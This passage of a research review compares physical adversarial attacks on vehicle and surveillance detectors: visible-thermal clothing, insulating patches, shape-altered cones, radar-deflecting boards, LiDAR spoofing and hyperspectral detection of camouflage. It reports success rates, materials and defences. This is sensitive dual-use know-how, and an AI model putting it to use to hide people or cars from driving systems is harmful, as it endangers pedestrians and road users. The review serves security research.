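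All three attacks target only the thermal band. The garment looks like an ordinary coat, so a colour detector running alongside the thermal one would probably still find its wearer in daylight.

### A suit for both bands

*Multispectral Invisible Coating* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2023) describes a design in which the same area works in both the visible and thermal bands. A transparent layer that emits little heat covers a printed pattern. Two of the researchers had already worked on a patch that placed a visible pattern and a thermal pattern side by side, which doubled its size.

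They attacked a mid-fusion pedestrian detector. Before making the suit, they digitally tested patterns computed for the visible band only, the thermal band only, or both. The table shows the detector's average precision, in per cent, on two sets of images.

| Attack | Surveillance scenes | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 76.3 |
| Visible band only | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| Thermal band only | 80.9 | 64.7 |
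| Both bands, side by side, same total area | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Both bands, side by side, four times the area | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| Both bands, layered | 12.1 | 19.5 |

In the surveillance scenes, the visible attack lowered the detector's score by 11.2 points and the thermal attack by 13.5, while the layered attack lowered it by 82.3, more than three times the sum of the other two. The detector evidently tolerated bad input from one camera as long as the other still showed a person. In the previous section's experiments, attacks on one sensor often made a fused model fail, but many of those attacks could change the whole image, whereas the pattern here covered only part of a person's body.

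This is the closest any of the studies comes to a matched comparison, and it suggests that a second band protects against a small patch designed for one band. But the researchers attacked only the fused detector. They would need to run the same attacks on a colour-only and a thermal-only detector to show how much of the resistance came from the second camera.

In the same comparison, an attacker who placed the two patterns side by side to cover both bands needed four times the area to come close to the layered design. The layered design avoids the extra area but needs a special film.

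Real materials limited the suit to three thermal levels, which weakened the attack only slightly. The attack lowered average precision by 82.3 points, and ten levels would have raised the loss to 87.0.

For the physical trial, a tailor made a whole suit with the pattern repeated across it. Kim and colleagues filmed a wearer turning at 6.5 metres and facing the cameras at 6 to 12 metres, producing 30 videos and 5,400 frames. They report success rates as curves by angle and distance, but give no overall rate and don't report how often the detector missed a person in ordinary clothes. The trial therefore shows that the suit can hide its wearer, but not how much more often it does so than ordinary clothes.

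### One patch for two detectors

In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used a simpler object, a patch of pale insulation that appears white in colour images and cool in thermal ones. The patch has no printed pattern, so the attack relies on its outline to fool both detectors.

The team attacked separate visible and thermal detectors and counted an attack as successful only when both missed the person. This matches a system that registers a person when either detector reports one. The attacker needed the detectors' confidence scores but did not need to know how the models worked.

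In the digital test, the attack succeeded on 73.33% of 120 image pairs against YOLOv3 and 69.17% against Faster R-CNN. The researchers chose images in which the detectors found the person with high confidence, and computed a new shape for each pair. Circles, squares, rectangles and triangles of the same size succeeded in 0% to 15% of cases, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

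For the physical test, the team filmed a person for 20 seconds in each setting, which gave about 200 frames. In the default setting, the person stood indoors, facing the camera from four metres away.

| Setting | Both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| Default | 73.5% |
| Turned by 15° | 67.0% |
| Turned by 30° | 46.5% |
| Six metres away | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

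Each figure rests on a very short recording, and the paper reports no miss rate for the same person without the patch.

An extended version of the paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), adds a design step that accounts for viewing angle, which raised the physical success rate by about 30 percentage points on average. The team also hid a vehicle in 96.5% of frames at one metre and 83.5% at five metres. According to Zhu, Liu and colleagues, that vehicle was a model car, which has no hot engine and is much easier to cover than a real one.

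### Sunlight and heated cloth

Two attacks from 2025 link the visible pattern to the thermal one. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, placed a printed board on the roof of a car and filmed it from drones with both kinds of camera. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so in daylight the print produces its own pattern of heat. The team describes the surface temperature with the formula

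T = (αG / εσ + T₀⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, T₀ is the air temperature in kelvin, and ε and σ are the emissivity and the physical constant introduced earlier. With G at 500 watts per square metre, an emissivity of 0.9 and air at 27 °C, a black surface (α = 0.9) would reach about 88 °C and a white one (α = 0.2) about 44 °C. Both temperatures are too high because the formula ignores cooling by the air.

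G is zero at night, so the formula gives every colour the same temperature. The thermal pattern should therefore disappear soon after sunset, when a thermal camera is most useful. Long and colleagues' argument that sunlight is present in both cloudy and sunny weather applies only during the day.

In digital tests on four sets of images, the patch hid 57.5% to 74.6% of the targets, compared with 2.4% to 19.2% for random patches. The physical evidence is weaker. The researchers report a working range of about 10 to 100 metres and show examples from all sides of the car. They also report "real world" success rates of 71.5% for the visible band and 75.6% for the thermal band, against at most 10.9% for single-colour boards. However, the 71.5% and 75.6% figures also appear among their digital results, so they are poor evidence of how often the board worked outdoors.

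The same group addressed conspicuousness in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025). Their T-shirt looks plain black until the wearer switches on its built-in heating. Within 50 seconds, a colour pattern appears on the cloth and the heat forms a separate pattern visible to the thermal camera. The researchers filmed the shirt in a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. It worked within about 35 degrees of head-on and up to 30 metres away. Beyond those limits, only the colour detector found the wearer again.

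The paper reports a physical success rate above 80% but gives no table of physical results. That rate is surprising for a system with both cameras, given the paper's digital results. Against YOLOv3, the colour pattern succeeded in 54.4% of cases on one set of images and the thermal pattern in 85.4% on another. If the system needs only one detector to report the target, the attack must fool both, so it cannot succeed in more than 54.4% of cases. If the two detectors failed independently, it would succeed in about 46%.

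### The trial with the best controls

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues ran the most informative trial. They tested their visible-thermal clothing against all the main types of fusion, filmed people from every direction, and included three control groups. Each part of the clothing has either printed colour or a covering that emits little heat, so the covering does not dim the print, which is a problem with the layered suit.

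The volunteers appeared in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. A phone and a thermal camera filmed them at the same time. The table shows how often each detector missed a person.

| Clothing | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | Visible only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random two-band pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
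| Patch from 2023 | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Computed two-band pattern | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The computed pattern succeeded in 71.0% of cases on average. The random pattern did no better than ordinary clothes, so the effect came from the computed design, not the materials.

The three fused detectors failed more often than either single-band detector. However, they also missed more people in ordinary clothes and belong to a different family of models, so their higher failure rate does not show that fusion makes a detector easier to fool.

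A system that accepts a detection from either the visible or the thermal detector might do better than these figures suggest, because it misses an object only when both fail. The two detectors failed in 61.2% and 64.4% of cases, so both failed in between 25.6% and 61.2% of cases. If the failures were independent, the figure would be about 39%. The table lists each detector's results separately, so it doesn't show how often both failed.

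#### Why the earlier patch did so much worse

In their own trial, the patch by Wei, Huang and colleagues had hidden its wearer from both detectors in 46.5% to 73.5% of frames. In this trial, each detector missed the person holding the patch only 21.0% to 33.4% of the time, including people it would have missed without the patch.

The viewing angle could explain most of the difference. Suppose that the patch hides its wearer 70% of the time within 30 degrees of head-on, and that from other directions the detector misses the person as often as in ordinary clothes. Those favourable angles cover 60 of 360 degrees, or one sixth. If all directions are equally common, the miss rate is

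0.70 × 1/6 + b × 5/6

where b is the rate for ordinary clothes. With b between 9.4% and 19.6%, the result is 19.5% to 28%, close to what the researchers measured. The patch may have worked about as well as its designers reported, but only from the front.

The new trial also differed in using newer detectors, distances of up to 15 metres and a patch made by a rival team. Success rates also depend on the minimum confidence score. When Long and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.7 in a digital test, their patch's success rate rose from 64.0% to 75.6%. The trials in this section used minimum scores of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

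### From rendered people to real ones

The two-band clothing succeeded in 99.6% of cases in digital tests, which placed computer-generated people in recorded street scenes. When real people wore physical versions of the clothing, the success rate fell to 71.0%. The drop is larger after correcting for people the detectors would have missed anyway.

| Attack | Digital success above baseline | Physical success above baseline |
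|---|---|---|
| Car stickers, thermal detector | 96% | 91% |
| Thermal garment, thermal detector | 86% | 79% indoors, 75% outdoors |
| Two-band clothing, average of five detectors | 99.6% | 66% |

The two-band clothing lost about 33 percentage points, the thermal garment 7 to 11, and the car stickers 5. A computed pattern may be harder to reproduce accurately when it has to work in two bands, since both the colours and the heat must be right. But the trials differ in other ways. The cameras were up to 15 metres from the two-band clothing, whereas the main trial of the thermal garment stopped at seven metres, just short of the distance at which its effect collapsed. Cloth also changes shape, unlike a car's body.

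Digital tests are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack will work in practice, though they remain useful for comparing designs. Even published digital success rates close to 100% are weak evidence that a car would fail to detect a pedestrian in such clothing for long enough to matter.

### Does a pattern work on a different detector?

An attacker rarely knows which detector a vehicle or camera uses. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues therefore computed patterns against four systems and tested each pattern digitally on those four and on four others. In the table, A marks the systems used to compute patterns and B marks those used only for testing. "Separate" means a visible and a thermal detector running side by side. Each column gives the success rates, in per cent, of the pattern computed against the system named in the heading. The researchers computed the combined pattern against all four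 A systems.

| System tested | Early A pattern | Mid A pattern | Late A pattern | Separate A pattern | Combined pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early A | 100.0 | 81.8 | 92.8 | 61.0 | 99.8 |
| Mid A | 99.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 |
| Late A | 11.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 38.2 | 99.4 |
| Separate A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| Early B | 95.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 94.8 |
| Mid B | 67.8 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 42.0 | 76.4 |
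| Late B | 96.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 78.6 | 97.4 |
| Separate B | 48.6 | 70.6 | 91.8 | 70.4 | 99.0 |

The low rates reported earlier for the early-fusion pattern did not hold across models with the same type of fusion. The pattern succeeded in 11.2% of cases on one late-fusion detector but 96.2% on the other, and in 1.0% of cases on one pair of separate detectors but 48.6% on the other. Resistance evidently depended on the particular model, so a defender could not infer it from a system's type of fusion.

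A single pattern computed against all four A systems raised success against the two resistant ones to 99.4% and 96.2%. The attacker had full knowledge of both, so only the B systems test whether the pattern transfers. It worked well against all of them, but they were already easy to fool. For each B system, the best pattern computed against a single system reached between 71.2% and 97.0%, and the combined pattern improved on it by at most 7.2 percentage points. No B system was as resistant as the separate A detectors, against which every pattern computed against a fused system failed almost completely. The experiment therefore does not show whether an attacker could fool a system that resistant without access to it.

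Attacks also transfer less well to other detectors when they are made physical. Zhu, Huang and colleagues made two thermal garments, one designed to fool YOLOv9 alone and the other to fool three detectors. They tested both on detectors they had not used in the design. The table gives two examples.

| Unseen detector | Garment computed against | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | One detector | 58.36% | 50.11% |
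| YOLOv8 | Three detectors | 80.28% | 68.33% |
| DINO | One detector | 26.27% | 18.55% |
| DINO | Three detectors | 70.49% | 57.29% |

The first garment probably worked so much better on YOLOv8 than on DINO because YOLOv8 is related to YOLOv9, while DINO has a different architecture. The second garment narrowed the gap. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can therefore compensate by designing against a varied set of models, though the attack will succeed somewhat less often on each.

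### Eight defences

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues also tested their attack against eight defences, and its success rate was at least 70% against each. One defence was adversarial training. Four others alter every image before detection, for example by smoothing it, compressing it or masking some of its pixels. The last three were recent methods, made specifically for object detectors, that look for adversarial patches or remove them.

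These results probably come from the digital tests, because in the physical trial the two single-band detectors missed fewer than 70% of people even without a defence. If so, some of the defences may have been more useful than the results suggest. A defence that cut the attack's digital success rate from nearly 100% to 70% might bring the physical rate well below 71%.

Defences against the other attacks also had modest effects, and all were tested digitally. Adversarial training was the most effective defence against the thermal garment, but it lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.38% to 75.10%. The researchers limited disrupted images to a tenth of the training data because a share of 20% or 30% reduced average precision on ordinary images by more than 10%. Adversarial training worked better against the insulating patch, lowering its success rate from 73.33% to 50.00%, compared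 with 64.17% for smoothing.

Smoothing has little to remove from a single-colour patch. Methods that cut out suspicious areas may hide a person wearing adversarial clothing as effectively as the attack would, because the clothing covers most of the visible person.

None of the eight defences uses the relationship between the two cameras. They do not include the fusion methods described in the previous section, which learn to give less weight to a sensor that disagrees with the others. Such methods might help against a printed shirt or an insulated coat alone, but clothing that hides its wearer in both bands leaves little disagreement for them to detect.

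### What these attacks cost

The table compares what the physical attacks require, using the five categories set out at the start. The knowledge category covers what the designers used to compute the attack.

| Attack | Bands | Knowledge | Materials | Size | How it looks | Viewing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stickers | Thermal | Full | About $0.20 and 13 minutes per sticker | Several areas of the car | Visible stickers | All round |
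| Thermal garment | Thermal | Full | Altered coat | Whole coat | Ordinary coat | All round, up to 8 m, not in great heat |
| Layered suit | Both | Full | Tailored suit and special film | Whole body | Bold print | Tested all round, up to 12 m |
| Insulating patch | Both | Confidence scores | Cheap insulation | Small part of the body | White shapes | From the front, 4–6 m |
| Roof board | Both | Full | Printed board | Under a third of the car's surface | Coloured board | From the air in daylight, 10–100 m |
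| Heated shirt | Both | Full for colour, scores for thermal | Heating and battery | Chest | Plain until heated | Within 35°, up to 30 m |
| Two-band clothing | Both | Full | Tailored clothes, common materials | Whole body | Patterned clothes | All round, 2–15 m |

Money is evidently not the main obstacle, but a lack of special materials can be, at least for a while. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues left the layered suit out of their physical trial because they lacked the film to reproduce it, but then got good results with materials that anyone can buy.

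How a second camera affects an attacker depends on which camera the system already has. An attacker facing a colour camera already wears a conspicuous pattern, and adding a thermal camera forces them to wear something that also changes how heat leaves the body. A coat that looks ordinary is enough to fool a thermal camera alone, but adding a colour camera forces the attacker to show a visible pattern. Human guards could notice that pattern, though it would matter little on an empty road. The heated shirt reduces this risk by hiding the pattern until the wearer needs it, but it requires a battery and a 50-second wait, and it works over a narrower range of angles.

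The attacks' size and viewing-angle requirements are harder to attribute to the second band. The insulating patch covers little of the body and works in two bands, but only from the front. The two-band clothing works from every side because it covers the whole person. Clothing designed for one band also has to cover most of the body to work from every side, so much of the need for coverage comes from the range of angles rather than the extra camera.

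A matched trial could separate these effects. Researchers would train the same detector design three times, once on colour images, once on thermal images and once on both. They would optimise clothing to fool each version, using the same materials and area, and film it alongside ordinary clothes and random patterns with colour and thermal cameras simultaneously. The benefit of the second band would be the drop in attack success, measured above the baseline of ordinary clothes and random patterns, or the extra area and materials needed to restore that success. The same method could test near infrared, which none of these physical trials included.

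## Physical objects against cameras, LiDAR and radar

A printed pattern that fools a camera has almost no effect on LiDAR or radar, which send out their own signals and measure distance or speed. An attacker has to control an object's shape, position or reflections to fool these sensors as well. Researchers have done this with ordinary-looking objects, and in one road trial a test car's camera, LiDAR and radar all missed a vehicle ahead in 90% of frames. But no study has compared how much protection these sensors give with how much an added optical band gives.

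### Sensors that send out their own signal

LiDAR emits infrared laser pulses and times their echoes. It calculates the distance to a surface as half the echo's travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from seven metres away arrives after about 47 nanoseconds. A surface's colour can affect the echo's strength but not its travel time, so a black shirt and a white one of the same cut produce nearly the same point cloud.

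Car radar typically uses radio waves about four millimetres long. It sends a wave whose frequency rises steadily, and the difference between the outgoing and echo frequencies gives the distance. Movement towards or away from the radar also shifts the echo's frequency, which gives the speed. Printing ink has almost no effect on the echo at this wavelength. Metal reflects the waves strongly. Smooth metal reflects them mostly in one direction, like a mirror, so the strength of the echo depends heavily on the surface's shape and angle.

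Visible-thermal clothing works because its makers can set colour and heat separately. An attacker cannot change an object's shape for only one sensor, because a dent that moves LiDAR points also alters the object's outline and shading in the camera image. However, a single change in shape may fool both sensors.

### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) were the first to test the common assumption that an attacker cannot deceive all of a driving system's sensors at once. They slightly changed the shapes of ordinary objects, which then looked worn or dented.

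The researchers attacked detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving platforms that use late fusion with fixed merging rules. They tested four pairs of camera and LiDAR detectors and had full knowledge of how each detector worked. An attack counted as a success only if both detectors in a pair missed the object, in which case no merging rule could recover it.

In digital tests, the team rendered the altered objects into 100 recorded street scenes, seven metres ahead of the car. The traffic cone and the bench went undetected in every scene. A toy car big enough for a child to sit in went undetected in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair. The detectors found the unaltered versions of all three objects in every scene.

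The changes moved each point on an object's surface by only about 3.3 centimetres on average. Random changes of similar size hid the cone in 8% of scenes, so the effect came from the computed shape. In a survey, 105 people found the altered cone as innocent as a normal one.

The physical evidence is more limited:

| Test | Sensors | Object | Unaltered object missed | Altered object missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
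| Rendered scenes | Camera and LiDAR | Cone, bench, toy car | 0% | 91–100% |
| Real road | LiDAR only | Full-size cube | 15% of 99 frames | 99% of 108 frames |
| Miniature road, detectors used in the design | Camera and LiDAR | Small cone | 1 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
| Miniature road, different LiDAR detector | Camera and LiDAR | Small cone | 4 of 20 positions | 17 of 20 positions |

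The road test covered only LiDAR because the team lost access to the car before testing both sensors. For the miniature test, the researchers printed a cone at less than a sixth of its real size and recorded it with a phone camera and a small LiDAR. The 20 positions lay within an area equivalent to about 40 by 40 centimetres on a real road, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent trials.

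Cao and colleagues therefore never recorded a full-size object with both sensors. They tested the cone in a driving simulator, where Apollo hit it in all 100 runs, but considered a test with a real self-driving car too costly and dangerous. They left neural-network fusion and radar for later work, and thought radar might make the attack harder but not impossible.

### Adding radar

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) first shows that radar can defeat an attack designed without it. In 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar signals, an earlier rooftop object designed to hide a car from camera and LiDAR reduced the camera's detections to 1% and LiDAR's to 51%. Radar still detected every car, so the attack never succeeded against all three sensors.

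The team then designed small boards to interfere with all three sensors. Each board's colours mainly affect the camera, its position mainly affects LiDAR, and its angle mainly affects radar, so the attacker can influence each sensor largely separately.

For the physical trial, the researchers drove a test car towards a sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres, while two drones held the boards near the sedan. In a further trial, they disguised the boards as an advertisement and a roof sign on the sedan. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor detected the sedan. The last figure is calculated from the other results in its row.

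| Trial | Frames | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | At least one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boards | 343 | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards held by drones | 351 | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Boards disguised as signs | 138 | 6% | 1% | 0% | 6–7% |

With the drones, the attack succeeded in 90% of frames, almost exactly the 89% that independent failures would produce (0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00). Requiring all three sensors to fail gave little protection because the attack on each one was already so effective. The visible-thermal clothing fooled each separate detector only 61% to 64% of the time, so a second sensor could help much more.

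No sensor detected the sedan beyond 15 metres. At least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames at distances between five and ten metres.

Unlike the other attacks, which mislead a learned model, the attack on radar exploits a detection threshold. The radar software ignores echoes below this threshold, which is set just above the background noise, and the boards deflected enough of the signal to keep the sedan's echo below it. Lowering the threshold would make the attack harder but cause more false alarms from trees and lamp posts.

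The boards are cheap and cover about a quarter of a square metre in total, but the attacker needs full knowledge of the detection system and has to choose a stretch of road, simulate it and compute where the boards should go. In the digital test, boards in computed positions hid the car in 94% of scenes, compared with 1% for boards that were placed randomly but otherwise optimised.

#### Three sensors that act like one

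Zhu, Miao and colleagues also estimated how much each sensor influences the result in seven fused systems. For each sensor, they varied the board property that mainly affects it, recorded the largest change in the system's final confidence, and converted these changes into shares. In the cascaded systems, detections from one sensor determine where the system looks in the data from the others.

| System | Fusion | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
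|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Late | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| BEVFusion | Mid | 81% | 19% | – |
| RadarNet | Mid | 90% | – | 10% |
| CRFNet | Mid | – | 77% | 23% |
| LFusion | Mid | – | 31% | 69% |
| RRPN | Cascaded | – | 1% | 99% |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 19% | 72% | 9% |

Only the late-fusion system relied on its sensors about equally. HD-FPNet uses cameras, LiDAR and radar, but the camera has nearly three quarters of the influence. Two of the three camera-radar systems depended mainly on radar, whereas camera disturbances affected the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested far more than disturbances to other sensors did. Knowing which sensors a vehicle has is therefore of little help in predicting which one an attacker has to fool.

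These shares are approximate because they also depend on how strongly the boards can affect each sensor. A system that relies on radar might look more balanced under an attack that was better at fooling cameras.

As a defence, the team retrained the detectors to be less sensitive to objects in the positions such an attack would use. This lowered the attack's success rate in the digital test from 94% to 50%.

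### What LiDAR adds to the attacker's task

None of the results so far show how much harder it is to fool a camera and LiDAR together than a camera alone. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison, but only with rendered objects. A language model repeatedly edited a text description of a person, and other software turned each description into a 3D figure. The researchers placed the figures 5 to 15 metres ahead of a car at 50 moments from recorded drives and showed each figure from four sides. The attack used only the detectors' bounding boxes and confidence scores.

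They designed figures against a camera detector, against a camera-LiDAR detector, or against both. The table shows how often each detector missed them.

| Figures designed against | Camera detector | Camera-LiDAR detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary figure) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Neither (random edits) | 14% | 35% | 14% |
| Camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Camera-LiDAR detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
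| Both detectors | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Figures designed against the camera detector hardly affected the fused one, which missed them 23% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary figures. Part of this resistance could come from the fused detector's different architecture. However, switching to another camera detector lowered the miss rate for figures designed against both detectors only from 68% to 58%. LiDAR therefore probably explains much of the resistance, though the experiment does not isolate its effect.

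Designing the attack for both detectors lowered its success rate against the camera detector by only ten percentage points. Its success rate against the fused detector was even higher than when the search targeted that detector alone, which suggests that the searches had not found the best possible attacks. Adding LiDAR therefore stopped an attack that ignored it but gave much less protection against one designed to account for it.

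For stealth, the figures had to keep the size and general shape of a pedestrian. Without that requirement, the joint success rate rose from 64% to 80%.

The paper also lists a joint success rate of 20.9% for the method of Cao and colleagues, far below the paper's own results. Li, Du and colleagues caution that the methods are not directly comparable because they assume different kinds of attacker. The 20.9% is also inconsistent with the paper's definition of joint success, because the same row gives 18.6% against the camera detector, and an attack cannot fool both detectors more often than it fools one of them.

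### False echoes that agree with the camera

A sensor that relies on echoes can also register false ones. Researchers have used lasers to make LiDAR record points where nothing exists. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a camera helps a system reject such points.

Combining a camera with LiDAR does protect a system when the attacker ignores the rest of the scene. False LiDAR points made to resemble a car fooled three of the four fused models in this test less than 5% of the time, because the camera showed no car there. One of the three was AVOD, which Park and colleagues deceived by changing only its camera image. The fourth model was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

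The protection failed when the false points lay in line with a real car, either closer to the vehicle than that car or farther away. A single camera records the direction of an object but not its distance, so the real car in the image appeared to confirm the false points. All eight systems in the study were vulnerable, including five that used fusion. For real cars 15 to 40 metres away, the attack could create a false detection in nearly every case. This is an upper limit, because the researchers tried many arrangements of points and counted a car as vulnerable if any of them worked.

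Hallyburton and colleagues used real equipment to place false points at different distances behind a car. They tested the effect on detectors using recorded and simulated data, and did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the target car and the laser moving.

Two sensors can check each other only on what both measure, which for a single camera and LiDAR is mainly direction. Like LiDAR, radar measures distance, so it could in principle expose these false points, but none of the systems in the study included radar.

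Khan's *Cross-Modal Phantom* simulated an attack on the camera and LiDAR together by inserting pictures of cars or pedestrians and matching LiDAR points into 400 recorded scenes. The detector reported the false object in 85.5% of them. The paper describes the target as an early-fusion system built on PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as a LiDAR-only detector. Such a detector might have reported the false objects from the LiDAR points alone if those points were realistic enough. The experiment used no attack hardware, so it did not test whether an attacker could produce these signals.

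### Few studies of fused systems, and few on the road

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven concerned fused systems, and it identifies four that made coordinated attacks on several sensors. One of the 48, the drone study, attacked camera, LiDAR and radar together.

Only 15 of the studies included real-world tests, and even fewer covered varied weather and light. Researchers who demonstrated an attack on one sensor often recommended fusion without testing whether it would stop that attack. Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute this gap partly to the cost of a coordinated attack, which requires several kinds of equipment and expertise, and partly to a belief that redundancy alone provides security.

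The shortage of road tests may matter less for LiDAR than for clothing, because a rigid printed shape changes less between computer and road than colours and heat on moving cloth do. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), a study of attacks on how vehicles locate themselves, supports this. It reports very similar effects in recorded data, driving software and a physical test, with three different LiDAR units, but still warns manufacturers not to rely on simulation alone. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that simulation can be an effective substitute for physical testing when judging whether an attack is physically feasible. Both studies concern LiDAR alone, so they do not show whether simulation is equally reliable when one object has to fool several sensors.

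### Compared with an added optical band

LiDAR and radar probably make attacks with printed patterns harder than a near-infrared band does. An attacker might overcome the near-infrared band by using different inks, but no ink changes where LiDAR records a surface.

Whether LiDAR and radar are harder to fool than a thermal camera depends on what the attacker wants to hide. Visible-thermal clothing hid walking people from every side. The physical attacks on LiDAR and radar hid a cube, a small cone and a car, and the attack on all three sensors required planning for a particular place. Ordinary clothing leaves the body's overall shape much the same, and none of these trials hid a walking person from a camera and LiDAR together. Distance sensors therefore seem likely to be the greater obstacle to hiding a pedestrian.

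For cars and other objects on the road, the advantage is less clear. The boards that fooled three sensors were cheap and had a 90% success rate, compared with an average of 71% for the two-band clothing. But the tests used different targets, detectors and distances, so these rates don't establish which sensors are harder to fool.

LiDAR and radar also give an attacker a new way to create false objects, by transmitting signals that the sensors can register as their own echoes. This is harder than printing a patch because it requires specialised equipment and a clear line of sight to the vehicle.

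No study has added a thermal camera, LiDAR and radar in turn to the same colour detector and measured how much harder each makes it to hide the same object. The reason to rank distance sensors above optical bands is therefore mainly how the sensors work, with some support from the rendered figures that fooled a camera detector but not a camera-LiDAR one.

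## Hyperspectral detection and trials of camouflage

Camouflage that matches vegetation in visible light usually differs from it in near or short-wave infrared, and a few well-chosen bands can reveal much of the difference. Most of the evidence comes from detectors that compare spectra pixel by pixel instead of recognising shapes. The camouflage trials used real objects and covered near and short-wave infrared, which none of the trials with adversarial clothing did, but almost none of them used camouflage designed to defeat the detector.

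### How a detector recognises a material

A spectral detector compares the band values of each pixel with those of a known material or of the surroundings. Manolakis, Marden and Shaw (2003) explain in *Hyperspectral Image Processing for Automatic Target Detection Applications* that this method suits objects too small to show a shape or partly hidden under foliage or a net. For example, a life jacket in the sea may be too small to show its shape but still stand out from the water by its colour.

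The simplest comparison treats a spectrum as an arrow in a space with one axis per band. Stronger light makes the arrow longer but does not turn it. The spectral angle between two arrows therefore measures how much the shapes of the two spectra differ:

θ = arccos( x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) )

Here x and y are the two spectra, x·y is the sum of their band-by-band products, and ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector x.

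Suppose that a leaf reflects 5% of blue light, 10% of green and 5% of red, which gives the spectrum (0.05, 0.10, 0.05), and that a green paint has exactly the same values. The angle between them is 0, so the two are metamers for a colour camera. Now add a near-infrared band in which the leaf reflects 0.45 and the paint 0.12. The product x·y is 0.015 + 0.45 × 0.12 = 0.069, and the arrows are 0.466 and 0.171 long:

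θ = arccos( 0.069 / (0.466 × 0.171) ) ≈ 30°

If the leaf is in shade and receives 40% of the light in every band, all four readings fall by the same proportion and its angle to a sunlit leaf stays at 0. The angle is therefore useful in patchy light, but it cannot separate two materials that differ only in brightness.

#### The matched filter

The spectral angle takes no account of how much the background varies. A matched filter does, and it also needs the spectrum of the material it is looking for:

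score = (t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ)

Here x is the pixel's spectrum, t is the target's spectrum and μ is the average spectrum of the background. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each band varies across the background and how the bands vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that are common in the background. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that each product is a single number. An average background pixel scores 0 and a pure target pixel scores 1.

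The matched filter and the adaptive cosine estimator are two very widely used methods for finding targets smaller than a pixel, according to *Multiple Instance Hyperspectral Target Characterization* (2016). Both make the same correction for the background, but the adaptive cosine estimator then compares only the directions of the spectra, as the spectral angle does. *Multi-Target Multiple Instance Learning for Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2019) recommends the matched filter for a target whose spectrum has the same shape as the background's but is brighter or darker.

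#### The anomaly score

A detector that does not know the target's spectrum can still measure how far a pixel lies from the background:

d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

This is the Mahalanobis distance, and the detector that uses it is called RX after its inventors, Reed and Xiaoli. With a single band, d is the number of standard deviations between the pixel and the average. If the near-infrared reflectance of the vegetation averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the green paint, with a reflectance of 0.12, lies (0.45 − 0.12) / 0.05 = 6.6 standard deviations away.

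With several bands, unusual combinations of values also raise the score. Suppose two bands each have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A pixel that is 0.05 above average in both bands scores 1.0, but a pixel that is 0.05 above average in one band and 0.05 below in the other scores 4.5.

### Natural variation and mixed pixels

The measured spectrum of a material varies. *Automatic Target Detection for Sparse Hyperspectral Images* (2019) lists the atmosphere, sensor noise, the material's composition and the geometry of the scene as causes. Manolakis, Marden and Shaw plotted 37 pixels of a vehicle and 8,232 pixels of trees in two bands, at about 700 and 1,250 nanometres. The two groups overlapped too much for either band alone to separate them, but when the researchers plotted one band against the other, the groups fell on either side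 of a curved line.

In the invented example, an older leaf might have the values (0.06, 0.11, 0.08, 0.40), about 6° from the first leaf. A detector that accepts both leaves as vegetation must tolerate an angle of at least about 6°. It would also accept a better paint that matched the first leaf in visible light and reflected 0.35 in near infrared, because that paint would be 4° from the first leaf.

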